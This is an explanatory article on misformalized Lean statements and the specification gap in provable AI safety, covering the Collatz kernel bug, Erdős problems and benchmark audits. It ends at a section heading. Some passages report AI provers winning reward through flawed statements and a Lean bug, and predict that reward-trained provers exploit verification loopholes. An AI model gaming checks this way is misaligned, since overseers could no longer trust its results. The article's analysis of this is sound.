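# Misformalized mathematics and the specification gap in provable AI safety

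## What does a machine-checked proof certify?

A proof assistant is a program in which people write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language, and the program checks every step of the proofs. Mathematicians use proof assistants to check long or disputed proofs, and engineers use them to prove that software does what it should. Examples include Isabelle and Rocq, but most recent work centres on Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft in the early 2010s. A non-profit, the Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), now develops it. In June, Lean FRO (2026) counted more than 250,000 installations and over 9,000 GitHub repositories that depend on Lean.

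A Lean user starts with a formal statement, a claim written precisely enough for a computer to check a proof of it. Words such as "continuous" and "compact" need exact definitions before a formal statement can use them, and most people take those from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems. The kernel, a small program inside Lean, then checks each step of the proof. According to Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference*, the kernel checks finished proofs and does nothing else. Lean also includes a large body of software that helps people find proofs. A bug there should do no harm, because the kernel still has to check whatever that software produces.

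The kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from what the author meant. A formal statement that does not faithfully capture the intended claim is a misformalization. The same problem arises with specifications, which are formal statements of what a system, program or theorem must satisfy. The difference between a specification and what its authors meant is called the specification gap. This gap matters for AI safety because some researchers hope to guarantee that an AI system is safe by having a computer check a proof that the system meets a written safety specification. The guarantee would not cover anything the authors left out of the specification.

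### One claim, from sentence to accepted proof

A first course in analysis includes the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. For sets of real numbers, "compact" means closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints. A function attains its maximum if its value at some point in the set is at least as large as its value at every other point. Without the endpoints, a continuous function may have no maximum. For example, on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, the function f(x) = x gets arbitrarily close to 1 but never equals it.

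*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits five collections of Lean problems that developers use to test provers, the AI systems that search for formal proofs. It divides the route from a sentence in ordinary language to a published result into five steps.

It begins with the informal claim, which may already be wrong. One problem in ProverBench, a collection from the company DeepSeek, gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy with two variables exchanged, and no care in translation can repair that. Next, a person or an AI system translates the claim into a formal statement. Here is a faithful Lean version of the maximum theorem, lightly adapted from one that Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, use as an illustration:

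```lean
theorem max_faithful {K : Set ℝ}
    (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

K is a set of real numbers. The conditions `hK` and `hne` require K to be compact and nonempty. The function f takes real numbers to real numbers, and `hf` requires it to be continuous on K. The conclusion, which follows the last colon, is that there is an x in K such that f(y) is at most f(x) for every y in K.

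Then a mathematician or a prover looks for a proof, and the kernel checks what they found. Lean treats a statement as a type, in the programming sense, and a proof as an object of that type, so checking a proof means checking that the object has that type. Finally, someone reports the outcome, as a theorem "verified in Lean" or as a score on a benchmark.

The kernel's check of the proof is the only step that provides certainty, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this point the trust boundary. The check establishes that this proof proves this formal statement. The kernel does not receive the English sentence as input, so it cannot check whether the formal statement matches it. It also has no control over what people report afterwards.

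### The same theorem, stated wrongly twice

Suppose the translator forgets to require that K has an element:

```lean
theorem max_no_nonempty {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

In words, the statement is that a continuous function on any compact set has a point where it is largest. This is false, because the empty set is compact and every function is continuous on it, but it contains no point x. In prose, hardly anyone would notice that "non-empty" is missing. Mathlib's own documentation states informally that a continuous function on a compact set takes its minimum and maximum values, and readers supply the condition without thinking. The formal theorem has to include the condition, because it could not be proved without it.

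Or suppose the translator keeps every condition and exchanges "there exists" with "for every":

```lean
theorem max_swapped {K : Set ℝ}
    (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

This means that for every point y in K, there is some x in K with f(x) ≥ f(y). Since x may now depend on y, we can choose x to be y itself. The same change turns "somebody in this room is at least as tall as everyone in it" into "for each person in this room, somebody in it is at least as tall". The complete proof is one line, `fun y hy => ⟨y, hy, le_rfl⟩`, which takes a point y and a proof that y lies in K, and returns y, that same proof, and a proof that f(y) ≤ f(y). It uses neither compactness nor continuity, and the kernel correctly accepts it.

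Lean accepts all three statements as well-formed. Mohammad and Sheikh point out that when a prover succeeds on the faithful version or the swapped one, its success doesn't show which one it was given. They also expect swapped errors to be the most likely in practice, because such statements remain provable. That seems to better explain why these errors survive than why people make them.

### Four ways to miss the intended claim

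- Too strong: the intended claim follows from the formal statement, but the formal statement asserts more. Forgetting the non-empty condition has this effect, since a theorem with fewer conditions covers more cases.
- Too weak: the formal statement follows from the intended claim, but the intended claim does not follow from it. The swapped theorem is an extreme instance. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a milder one, a problem that asks for an inequality and for the cases of equality, where the Lean version kept only the inequality.
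- Vacuous: the conditions can never all hold at once, so the statement is true and applies to nothing. An early formalization in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, tried to pick out the smallest number with a certain periodicity property by requiring that no smaller number have it. Some smaller number always had it, trivially, so nothing could meet the condition.
- About something else: neither claim follows from the other. Lean's arithmetic conventions are a common cause. For natural numbers Lean computes 2 − 3 as 0, and it sets 2/0 to 0 as well, so a formula copied faithfully from a textbook can concern different quantities from those in the textbook.

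A formal statement that is stronger than intended can still be true. Ammanamanchi and colleagues illustrate missing conditions with an exercise from Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook, which asks for a subspace that meets the null space of a linear map only at zero and that the map sends onto its whole range. The Lean version omits the condition that the space is finite-dimensional. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that the theorem needs this condition, but the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's standard axioms, implies that every subspace of a vector space has a complement, so the Lean version is a true generalisation of the exercise. They also describe missing conditions as making a statement weaker and easier to prove, but removing a condition makes a statement stronger and harder to prove.

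"Follows from" also needs a loose reading. In strict logic, any two proved theorems imply each other, so the swapped theorem and the faithful one are equivalent. Mohammad and Sheikh define faithfulness by provable equivalence, which, taken literally, counts the swapped theorem as faithful. In practice the two differ because deriving the faithful theorem from the swapped one amounts to proving the whole theorem again. Mohammad and Sheikh's actual test comes closer to capturing this difference, since it gives Lean only 30 seconds to prove each implication.

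### Why false statements surface and weak ones pass

Nobody can prove a false statement, so after enough failures someone looks for a counterexample. For the maximum theorem, they would soon find the empty set. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 benchmark problems that were unprovable as written because of mechanically proven defects, corrected the statements by hand, and ran two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two.

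Those are small numbers, and they also show the safeguard's limits. A prover that solves three sound problems in 20 fails on most sound problems, so its failure suggests a false statement only when someone has reason to find that failure surprising. The safeguard also does not work when people assume the false statement instead of trying to prove it, because any conclusion then follows.

Weak and vacuous statements cause no such trouble. A prover finds a proof, often quickly, the kernel accepts it, and people have the result they wanted and little reason to reread the statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that provers' pass rates on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, dropped when the weakened statements were repaired. This has also happened outside benchmarks, where an AI system "solved" an open problem of Paul Erdős in a weaker form than he intended.

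### When the checker itself is wrong

In everything so far the kernel did its job. It is also a piece of software, and in July 2026 it failed.

The Collatz conjecture, open since 1937, holds that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence runs through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 before reaching 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar, a specialist in formal verification, published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof gave no example of a number that fails to reach 1, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026). An explicit number would have let others try to test the result by separate means, but without one they had only the proof checker to rely on.

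The Lean kernel had omitted a check on one part of a particular kind of definition, which made it possible to "prove" any statement, even a false one. This account comes from de Moura's postmortem, which skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length on the discussion site Tildes. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the bug to a short example and reported it on 28 July. The developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day in Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). De Moura describes the bug as a fault in the implementation, not in Lean's underlying logic. Six days earlier, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) had fixed a separate kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Isabelle and many other proof assistants have also had soundness bugs, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post on the Collatz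 case.

The usual defence is a second checker, because a bad proof then has to get past two programs with different code. Several people have written independent kernels for Lean, including nanoda, in Rust, and Carneiro's lean4lean, in Lean itself. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reports that his checker ran 20 to 50 per cent slower than the original and could verify the whole of Mathlib.

The Collatz proof got past both, at least in the version of nanoda that was a week out of date. Nanoda had a bug unrelated to the kernel's. Its developer had already fixed that bug by the time anyone reported the kernel's, so an up-to-date copy would have caught the false proof. Lean4lean shared the kernel's bug because its code for this kind of definition is a port of the kernel's, so it provides little independent checking there. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since the false proof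 needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both programs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. If it had, the two failures were less independent than they look. Lean FRO's release notes also record another kernel bug where nanoda accepted the same false proof as the kernel.

Before version 4.20.0, a bug in one of Lean's proof-search commands could make it report success although no proof had passed the ordinary kernel check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues traced at least three proofs claimed by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to this bug, which the developers have fixed.

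A wrong statement is a different sort of failure. The chance that a "verified" result does not hold as its author meant it is at most the sum of two terms:

P(result fails as meant) ≤ P(statement is unfaithful) + P(checkers accept a bad proof)

Each additional independent checker shrinks the second term, as do faster repairs, but neither affects the first. Every kernel written for Lean would correctly accept the swapped maximum theorem.

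Lean's developers offer a tool, comparator, that checks whether a submitted proof proves exactly the statement someone wrote beforehand in a trusted environment. Lean FRO recommends it for high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI", proof marketplaces, and competitions with large rewards. The tool prevents anyone from substituting an easier statement, but it doesn't help if the trusted person wrote the wrong statement.

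Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, asks four questions of any proof "verified in Lean", according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*: whether the statement is the right one, whether the file compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. Software can do most of the work of answering the last three. The first needs a person who understands the mathematics, and its difficulty depends on the statement. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in roughly 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone can read. But people could judge the statement he proved, because it was a single line that someone else had already written in Mathlib. OpenAI's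 Lean proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow has passed the checkers, but mathematicians still dispute whether it answers the original question, according to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*.

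## How does a wrong statement come to be proved?

The best-documented cases come from open problems. When a prover settles an open question, people have no known answer to check the result against, as they would for a textbook exercise, so they can only compare the formal statement with the question.

Many of these questions come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of problems, often in a sentence or two, before his death in 1996. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on the Erdős Problems website, and Google DeepMind maintains a public collection of Lean versions of these and other open problems. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper by the maintainers of the Lean collection, that collection holds 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open research questions. Each open question has a placeholder where the proof should go, and anyone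 can run a prover on it.

### Problem 124 and its two versions

Pick some whole numbers of at least 3, call them bases, and list the powers of each, starting with 1. For base 3 the list begins 1, 3, 9, 27. Problem 124 asks whether sums of these powers, using each entry of each list at most once, give every sufficiently large whole number. The bases d₁, …, dᵣ have to satisfy one condition:

1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1

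The bases 3, 4 and 7 meet the condition exactly, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. We can use them to write 6 as 4 + 1 + 1, taking one 1 from the list for 3 and the other from the list for 7.

On 30 November Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server, reported that Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, had proved this in Lean "all by itself". The mathematician Boris Alexeev had run it on the statement in DeepMind's collection. Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the problem should first confirm that the Lean statement was right, and that there seemed to be some issue with it. About three hours after the announcement, Bloom concluded that the proof was correct but answered only one of the two questions Erdős had asked.

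Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li asked the harder question in a 1996 paper. In their version, k is a fixed whole number and the sums may use only powers from dᵏ upwards, which excludes the 1s when k ≥ 1. The bases must also have no common factor, because a common factor would divide every sum. Erdős, writing alone, asked the easier question, with the 1s, in two problem collections from 1997.

With the 1s, the proof is short. We merge all the lists into one, in increasing order. Suppose the next entry is x, the entries before it add up to S, and we can already make every number from 0 to S. Adding x gives us every number from x to x + S, which leaves no gap as long as x ≤ S + 1. For a single base d, the powers below x are 1, d, …, dᵗ, where dᵗ⁺¹ ≥ x. They add up to (dᵗ⁺¹ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Summing over all the bases, S is at least (x − 1) times the left-hand side of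 the condition above. Under that condition, the left-hand side is at least 1, so S ≥ x − 1. No gap ever appears, and we can make every whole number. Mathematicians call the gap argument Brown's criterion.

Without the 1s, the same calculation falls short of x − 1 by a fixed amount whenever the left-hand side equals 1. Some small numbers also can't be made, such as 5 and 6 from sums of distinct terms in 3, 4, 7, 9 and so on.

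Reports of the episode disagree about where the fault lay. The Lean statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis, as *Formal Conjectures* acknowledges, but Aristotle's proof never used it, so the proof answers the 1997 question in full. The question was easy because of how Erdős stated it in print, so a perfect translation would have been just as easy. Google DeepMind's documentation page, *Erdős Problem 124*, now states the two versions as separate theorems. It credits the version with the 1s to Alexeev and Aristotle, and lists the version without them only as a conjecture of Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li.

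It is less clear whether the 1997 wording was a mistake. Bloom thought it possible that Erdős meant the harder question and miswrote it, though he called this pure speculation. He also pointed out that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. In that case, Erdős may have meant the easy question and wrongly thought it was hard.

### Loopholes in the printed question

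Problem 728 has a clearer fault in the source. Writing n! for the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, the problem is to find a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, with a and b both greater than εn and a + b greater than n + C log n. In the first Lean version, the task was to find such numbers for every positive ε and C.

If ε is below 1, we can set a = b = n. Both products then equal n!·n!, so one divides the other, and a + b exceeds n by n, which is more than C log n for large n. For larger ε, we can take n = 1, a = m and b = m + 1 with m large, because (2m)! is always a multiple of m!·(m + 1)!. Erdős almost certainly did not intend either solution.

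*Formal Conjectures* attributes the trouble to two omissions in the original text, which did not require ε to be small and set no upper limit on a + b − n. The corrected statement takes ε small and requires a + b − n to lie between C log n and C′ log n, for any C and any larger C′. If a = n, then b must be of order log n, which is far less than εn for large n.

Kevin Barreto then used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro with Aristotle to produce a Lean proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) presents the problem as the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved by an AI system on its own. The result concerns a logarithmic gap, the range that the correction introduced, so the claim of a full resolution depends on a reconstruction of what Erdős left out. That reconstruction seems sensible, but a proof checker had no part in choosing it.

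Problem 918 is about infinite graphs, and its wording changed when Erdős repeated it. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and its chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to colour the points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The symbols ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ stand for the three smallest infinite sizes. In 1968 Erdős and András Hajnal asked whether some graph with ℵ₂ points has chromatic number ℵ₂ although every part of it with ℵ₁ points has chromatic number at most ℵ₀. When Erdős repeated the question in 1969, he left out "at most". An internal draft at DeepMind required exactly ℵ₀.

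No graph can meet that requirement. When any ℵ₁ points are coloured with ℵ₀ colours, some colour must fall on ℵ₁ of them, and those points have no lines between them. They form a part with ℵ₁ points that needs only one colour, so the answer to the draft question is a trivial "no". Commenters on the Erdős Problems website found a trivial solution for the case where a part may drop lines, and AlphaProof, DeepMind's prover, found one for the case where a part keeps all the lines between its points. The maintainers then put back "at most".

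Problem 978 lacked conditions that its readers were presumably meant to supply. It asked whether, for a polynomial f of degree k with whole-number coefficients, there are infinitely many n for which no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides f(n). After several attempts to formalize it, the English version gained three conditions: k is greater than 3, k is not a power of two, and for every prime p there is some n for which pᵏ⁻² does not divide f(n).

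For k = 3 the original question asks for values that no prime divides, which must be 1 or −1, and f(n) can equal these only finitely often. The condition about primes excludes a less obvious case. Take f(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4) + 8, which has degree 5. The product of five consecutive whole numbers is always a multiple of 120, and therefore of 8, so every value of f is a multiple of 8 = 2³ and none is 3-power-free. The answer for this f is "no", for a reason that has little to do with the question. Since 5 is greater than 3 and not a power of two, f satisfies the other two conditions.

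### Lean terms with another meaning

A Lean statement can differ from a correct source because the translator misunderstood a library term. Problem 274 is about groups, such as the hours 0 to 5 on a six-hour clock. The hours {0, 3} form a subgroup, since adding any two of them gives one of them. Shifting a subgroup gives a coset, such as {1, 4}. The cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5} form an exact covering, meaning that each hour is in exactly one of them, but they all have the same size. The problem is whether any group has an exact covering by two or more cosets of different sizes.

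The first Lean version applied Mathlib's notion of a partition to subgroups. Under that definition, subgroups make up the whole group if combining their members can produce every element, even if some elements lie in none of the subgroups. So {0, 3} and {0, 2, 4}, which also have different sizes, make up the six-hour clock, because 3 + 4 comes round to 1 and 3 + 2 is 5. But neither subgroup contains 1 or 5, and both contain 0. If the statement had asked for one such group, the answer would have been yes, with the clock as an example.

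The first version also mistakenly introduced the group outside the question, so a single yes-or-no answer had to be correct for every group. The maintainers moved the group inside the question and wrote their own definition of an exact covering, which explicitly requires that the cosets don't overlap and that their union is the whole group.

One overlooked case can change what a definition means. A group has polynomial growth if the number of elements within n steps of the starting element is at most C·nᵈ, for some constants C and d. An early version in the same collection required this for every n, including 0. There is one element within zero steps, but C·0ᵈ is 0 unless d = 0, where Lean takes 0⁰ to be 1. So d had to be 0, which makes the bound constant, and only finite groups satisfy a constant bound. The corrected definition requires the bound only for n > 0.

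Misplaced parentheses caused a similar error in Problem 1054, where the question is whether a certain ratio f(n)/n has an infinite upper limit. In the Lean version, the question became whether the ratio itself is infinite for infinitely many n, but the ratio is always finite.

No object meets the conditions of the vacuous CombiBench problem, so a proof needs no combinatorics. The smaller number that always had the periodicity property is probably 0, since shifting a sequence by no places leaves it unchanged. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that Lean's `simp` command proves that case at once. A prover can then use `exfalso`, which discards the goal, and find a contradiction among the hypotheses.

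### A counterexample with an "if" in front

Sometimes the formal statement is accurate, but people misread it because they leave out its assumptions. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the number of pairs exactly distance 1 apart among n points in the plane can grow only slightly faster than n. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced a counterexample that one of its models had found. Nine mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) published a shorter version that they had checked by hand in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. They said that the argument relies crucially on older ideas, including those of Golod and Shafarevich from the 1960s.

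Buzzard describes what followed in a 2026 post on his Xena Project blog, *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. He first asked whether there was a Lean proof, and there wasn't. Six days after the announcement, Mike Freedman, a Fields medallist who works for Logical Intelligence, wrote to him that the company's system had formalized the whole paper. Buzzard and his colleague Thomas Browning looked at the code and found it proved that a deep theorem of number theory implies the counterexample. The theorem takes more than 100 pages to prove, and nobody had yet formalized the theory behind it.

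Logical Intelligence's own account, *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026), opens by saying that the company "formally verified the result in Lean 4". It later explains that the 33,087-line proof is conditional on two textbook theorems, and it states both. (Buzzard refers to a single theorem.) The prover started with around 30 such assumptions and reduced them to two.

Both theorems concern the number of generators d and the number of relations r needed to describe certain groups. By the Golod–Shafarevich inequality, a finite group of the relevant kind has d² < 4r. By Shafarevich's other theorem, a group arising from a number field has an r that exceeds d by at most a fixed amount, which depends on the field. When d is large enough, a finite group can't satisfy both bounds, so the group must be infinite.

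After the prover's first attempt, Buzzard found errors in how it had stated the assumed theorems, and the prover corrected them in a second round. Logical Intelligence does not describe the errors, but a hypothetical example shows how one could matter. The Golod–Shafarevich inequality applies only to groups with more than one element. For the one-element group, d and r are both 0, and the inequality becomes 0 < 0. A Lean version without that restriction would be false, and anything can be derived from a false assumption, including a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture. The kernel would accept the derivation. The company ran the comparator tool with two kernels and had mathematicians check how the conjecture and the assumed theorems were stated, which the software could not do.

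On 26 June Alexeev, who by then worked at OpenAI, announced a proof that assumed nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol had written 1.2 million lines of Lean for it in three weeks. That is about 36 times the length of the conditional proof, though the two systems may differ in how verbose they are. With the new proof, readers no longer had to judge the wording of any assumed theorem.

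Several claims of differing difficulty are called the "unit-distance conjecture". The carefully titled Lean project *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* disproves the bound n^(1 + C/log log n) with a single constant C for all n. It formalizes a one-page disproof by Levent Alpöge and uses only the standard axioms. Mathematicians also use a looser form, in which the exponent only has to approach 1 as n grows. Disproving the looser form also disproves the single-constant bound, but disproving the single-constant bound leaves the looser form open.

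### Why provers reach flawed statements first

Developers often run a prover over an entire collection of formal statements and see what it solves. A correctly stated open question may still be open because it is hard, but a statement with a loophole may be no harder than an exercise. So the prover tends to settle the flawed statements first.

A prover can't prove a false statement, but this offers less protection here than elsewhere because DeepMind's collection also lets it try to prove the negation. If a conjecture as stated is false only because someone left out a condition, the refutation looks like a counterexample to the intended conjecture. Problem 728 as first written had a trivial "yes" answer, and Problem 918 had a trivial "no" answer.

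Here is a hypothetical calculation. Suppose a collection has 1,000 open statements, of which 50 are flawed and easy and 950 are sound. A prover settles 80% of the flawed ones, which makes 40. How many of its solutions concern flawed statements depends on how well it does on the sound ones:

| Sound statements it settles | Solutions to sound statements | Solutions to flawed statements | Share of solutions that concern flawed statements |
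|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 40 | 81% |
| 4.2% | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| 20% | 190 | 40 | 17% |

In the top row, 95% of the statements are sound, yet about 40 of the roughly 50 "solutions" are to flawed ones. That share falls as the prover improves and solves more of the sound statements. But the 40 solutions to flawed statements remain, and people may check each result less carefully when there are 230 of them.

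The same calculation applies to a single surprising success. Suppose a statement has a 5% chance of being flawed and easy, and the prover would have a one in 1,000 chance of proving it if it were sound. Once the prover succeeds, the chance that the statement is flawed is about 98%. Statements of famous problems are more likely to be right because mathematicians check them more carefully. But even if that scrutiny cuts the initial chance of a flaw to one in 1,000, the chance after a success is still about 44%. So the more a result surprises experts, the more closely they should read the statement before they read the proof.

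DeepMind's experience fits this. *Formal Conjectures* reports that when the maintainers inspect what their provers have proved or disproved, they mostly find misformalizations, and that they check any result on an open conjecture by hand. There are also signs of progress towards the bottom row of the table. DeepMind's first runs on a fixed sample of 100 open statements, with modest budgets, solved none. The maintainers have since marked 17 as solved, 13 of them with a formal proof, though three turned out to have been settled in older literature. Many people and systems contributed to that total, so it overstates what one prover can do in one run.

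A prover can prove a wrong statement without looking for loopholes. Suppose a specification admits every solution its author would accept, plus some that the author would reject. If one of the unacceptable solutions is easier than every acceptable one, a system that looks for the easiest solution will return it, because nothing in the search represents what the author meant. The same argument applies to systems that write programs to meet a specification or choose actions under a formal safety condition.

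Training can strengthen this tendency, since a prover rewarded for each accepted proof learns whatever gets proofs accepted. Ammanamanchi and colleagues predict that provers trained this way will find and exploit any loophole in verification that raises their reward. Their evidence is a handful of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs that relied on a bug in Lean, which is weak support for so broad a claim. But a prover doesn't need a bug to prove a wrong statement. Aristotle proved the formal statement of Problem 124 exactly as written. A stronger prover will prove more of the sound statements, but it is also more likely to find the easy proof that a flawed statement allows.

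## How often do formal statements miss their meaning?

Measuring how often formal statements miss their meaning requires comparing a set of them with their sources and counting the mismatches. Several groups have done some version of this since 2025. Their figures range from about 2% to more than half, mostly because the groups counted different things.

### The repairs in one reviewed collection

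DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures* collection has the longest public record of corrected errors. It lists 291 misformalizations that its maintainers have fixed and sorts them into six types on three levels. At the translation level, the English was accurate and explicit, and the error came from writing the Lean. At the underspecified level, the English was accurate but left something unsaid. At the source level, the English did not say what its author intended.

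| Type | Level | What goes wrong | Cases fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | Translation | The Lean version drops a stated condition or mixes up quantifiers or connectives | 140 |
| Semantic | Translation | The translator overlooks how Lean or Mathlib defines something | 103 |
| Implicit convention | Underspecified | The source relies on a condition that specialists take for granted | 23 |
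| Reporting | Source | The wording changed as people repeated it | 15 |
| Syntactic | Translation | Lean groups the symbols differently from what the translator expected | 9 |
| Mathematical | Source | The source contains a real mathematical error or clearly isn't what its author meant | 1 |

The misplaced parentheses in Problem 1054 were a syntactic error, and Problem 728 has the only mathematical error. One semantic error was in the collection's first definition of a polynomial with odd coefficients, which required the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every i. A polynomial's coefficients above its degree are all 0, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition.

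Translation errors make up 252 of the 291 cases, or 87%. Several of the Erdős problems in the last section had faults in the source, so they aren't representative of where errors usually arise. The count of 16 source errors is probably too low, though, because reviewers mainly compare the Lean with the English, and a perfect translation of a wrong sentence passes that comparison. Some errors are also hard to assign to one level. The maintainers filed one Erdős problem under implicit conventions because the website had "subgraph" where the question needed "induced subgraph", but they add that it might count as a reporting error, since Erdős's own paper had the right term.

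Dividing 291 by the 7,559 statements in the collection gives 3.8%, but this is not an error rate. The 291 includes only errors that somebody noticed and fixed. The 7,559 includes 2,752 supporting statements, which are much simpler than the research problems, and about 98% of them have proofs. Most are test lemmas, which are small, easily judged facts that contributors prove about a new definition to show that it behaves as intended.

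### One hundred statements drawn at random

The maintainers also have a figure with a proper denominator. For the first frozen release of the collection, they drew 100 statements uniformly at random from everything not marked as an open problem. After the release, they audited all 100, combining fixes already made in the repository with checks by hand and by AI models. They found 14 unfaithful statements:

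- 7 had shifted slightly in meaning but were still valid problems, at least as hard as the intended ones
- 4 were unprovable as written
- 3 were weaker than intended, and at most 2 of those had a trivial proof.

*Formal Conjectures* calls 14% a lower bound. Even if the auditors missed nothing, a 14% result from a sample of this size is consistent with a true share of about 9% to 22%.

The rate for research mathematics may well be higher. The sample contained 50 solved research problems, 7 textbook problems and 43 supporting statements. The 14 errors are not broken down by kind, but if they all fell among the 57 research and textbook problems, the rate there would be about 25%. The sample contained no open problems, where a trivial proof does the most damage.

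These statements had been checked more than most. Someone with Lean expertise and knowledge of the relevant mathematics must review every contribution, and core Mathlib maintainers and outside experts audited the initial set before its release in May 2025.

The 14 errors matter little for scoring provers. The four unprovable statements cap the score at 96%, and the best system in the published comparison, Claude Opus 5 with access to Lean tools, scored 68%. The three weak statements could raise a score by at most three points. Someone who wants to rely on one particular theorem has more reason to worry. The seven slight shifts matter to that person too, because a correct proof of a shifted statement proves a slightly different theorem from the intended one.

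### Why 4,833 warnings are not 4,833 errors

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for defects by running a set of checking programs over 13 released variants of five benchmarks, with 10,318 entries in total. The programs produced 4,833 findings, or about 47 for every 100 entries.

A typical checker looks for a risky pattern, such as a division a/b, and tries to prove from the theorem's conditions that b is not zero. If Lean's automatic tactics can't prove that, the checker issues a warning, even if the conditions do rule out zero in a form that the tactics can't use, for example inside the definition of a structure. The largest group, 1,518 findings, concerns division by zero. Ammanamanchi and colleagues labelled 55 such warnings from ProverBench by hand and judged 42 real, meaning that no condition ruled out the bad case.

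That 76% can't simply be applied to the whole corpus. The 55 warnings include 15 about subtraction, but the corpus-wide count lists only 7 subtraction warnings for ProverBench, so the two counts must come from different runs. Some statements also trigger several warnings, and the same statement can appear in several variants. Seven of the 13 variants are versions of one benchmark, miniF2F, and two of those seven contain the same Lean statements divided differently.

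The arithmetic checkers also miss errors. The maximum theorem with its quantifiers swapped contains no division, subtraction or square root, so none of them would flag it.

The firmer number is the 398 findings that come with a machine-checked certificate. Apparently 199 of them flag axioms that ProverBench files declare for themselves. Such an axiom asserts a fact without proof, so a prover could cite it and skip the work. That is a serious fault in a test of provers, but it doesn't show that anyone mistranslated the problem. The other 199, or 1.9% of the entries, are cases such as a counterexample to the statement or a contradiction among its conditions. In FormalMath, the largest benchmark, the figure is 141 in 5,560, or 2.5%. These are minimum rates for defects simple enough for a program to prove.

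### miniF2F, checked by hand

Researchers have used miniF2F since 2021 to compare provers. It has 488 problems from textbooks and competitions, each in English and in Lean, split into a test half and a validation half. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared every English statement with its Lean version by hand. They found that more than half of the pairs didn't match, and they corrected over 300 Lean statements.

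Their standard was strict. They counted a mismatch if a competition asked for an answer and the Lean version supplied it, although this is a common way to turn such a question into a theorem. Sixteen problems (3.3%) were unprovable. They classed 88 as simplified and another 81 (17%) as excessively simplified, meaning that the Lean version significantly altered the goal. Together, the simplified problems outnumbered the unprovable ones by about ten to one.

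The corrections moved scores in both directions. Here are the results for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on the test half, where the totals in the last row are converted from percentages:

| Fault in the original statement | Problems | Proved before correction | Proved after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprovable | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| Simplified | 40 | 36 | 29 |
| Excessively simplified | 45 | 37 | 27 |
| All test problems, faulty or not | 244 | 179 (73.4%) | 166 (68.1%) |

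The overall score fell by about five percentage points, the net result of gaining 5 problems and losing 17. In a benchmark with more unprovable statements and fewer simplified ones, the gains and losses could cancel, and the score would look stable even though many statements were wrong. The repairs by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, described earlier, also moved scores in both directions.

The corrected miniF2F may still contain errors. Ospanov and colleagues say they supply a formal proof for every problem in it, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues report eight certified defects in each of its two versions, including three counterexamples. A statement with a valid proof can't have a counterexample, so either one group is mistaken or they examined different copies. Anyone could settle this by running the proofs.

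### Scoring the translation together with the proof

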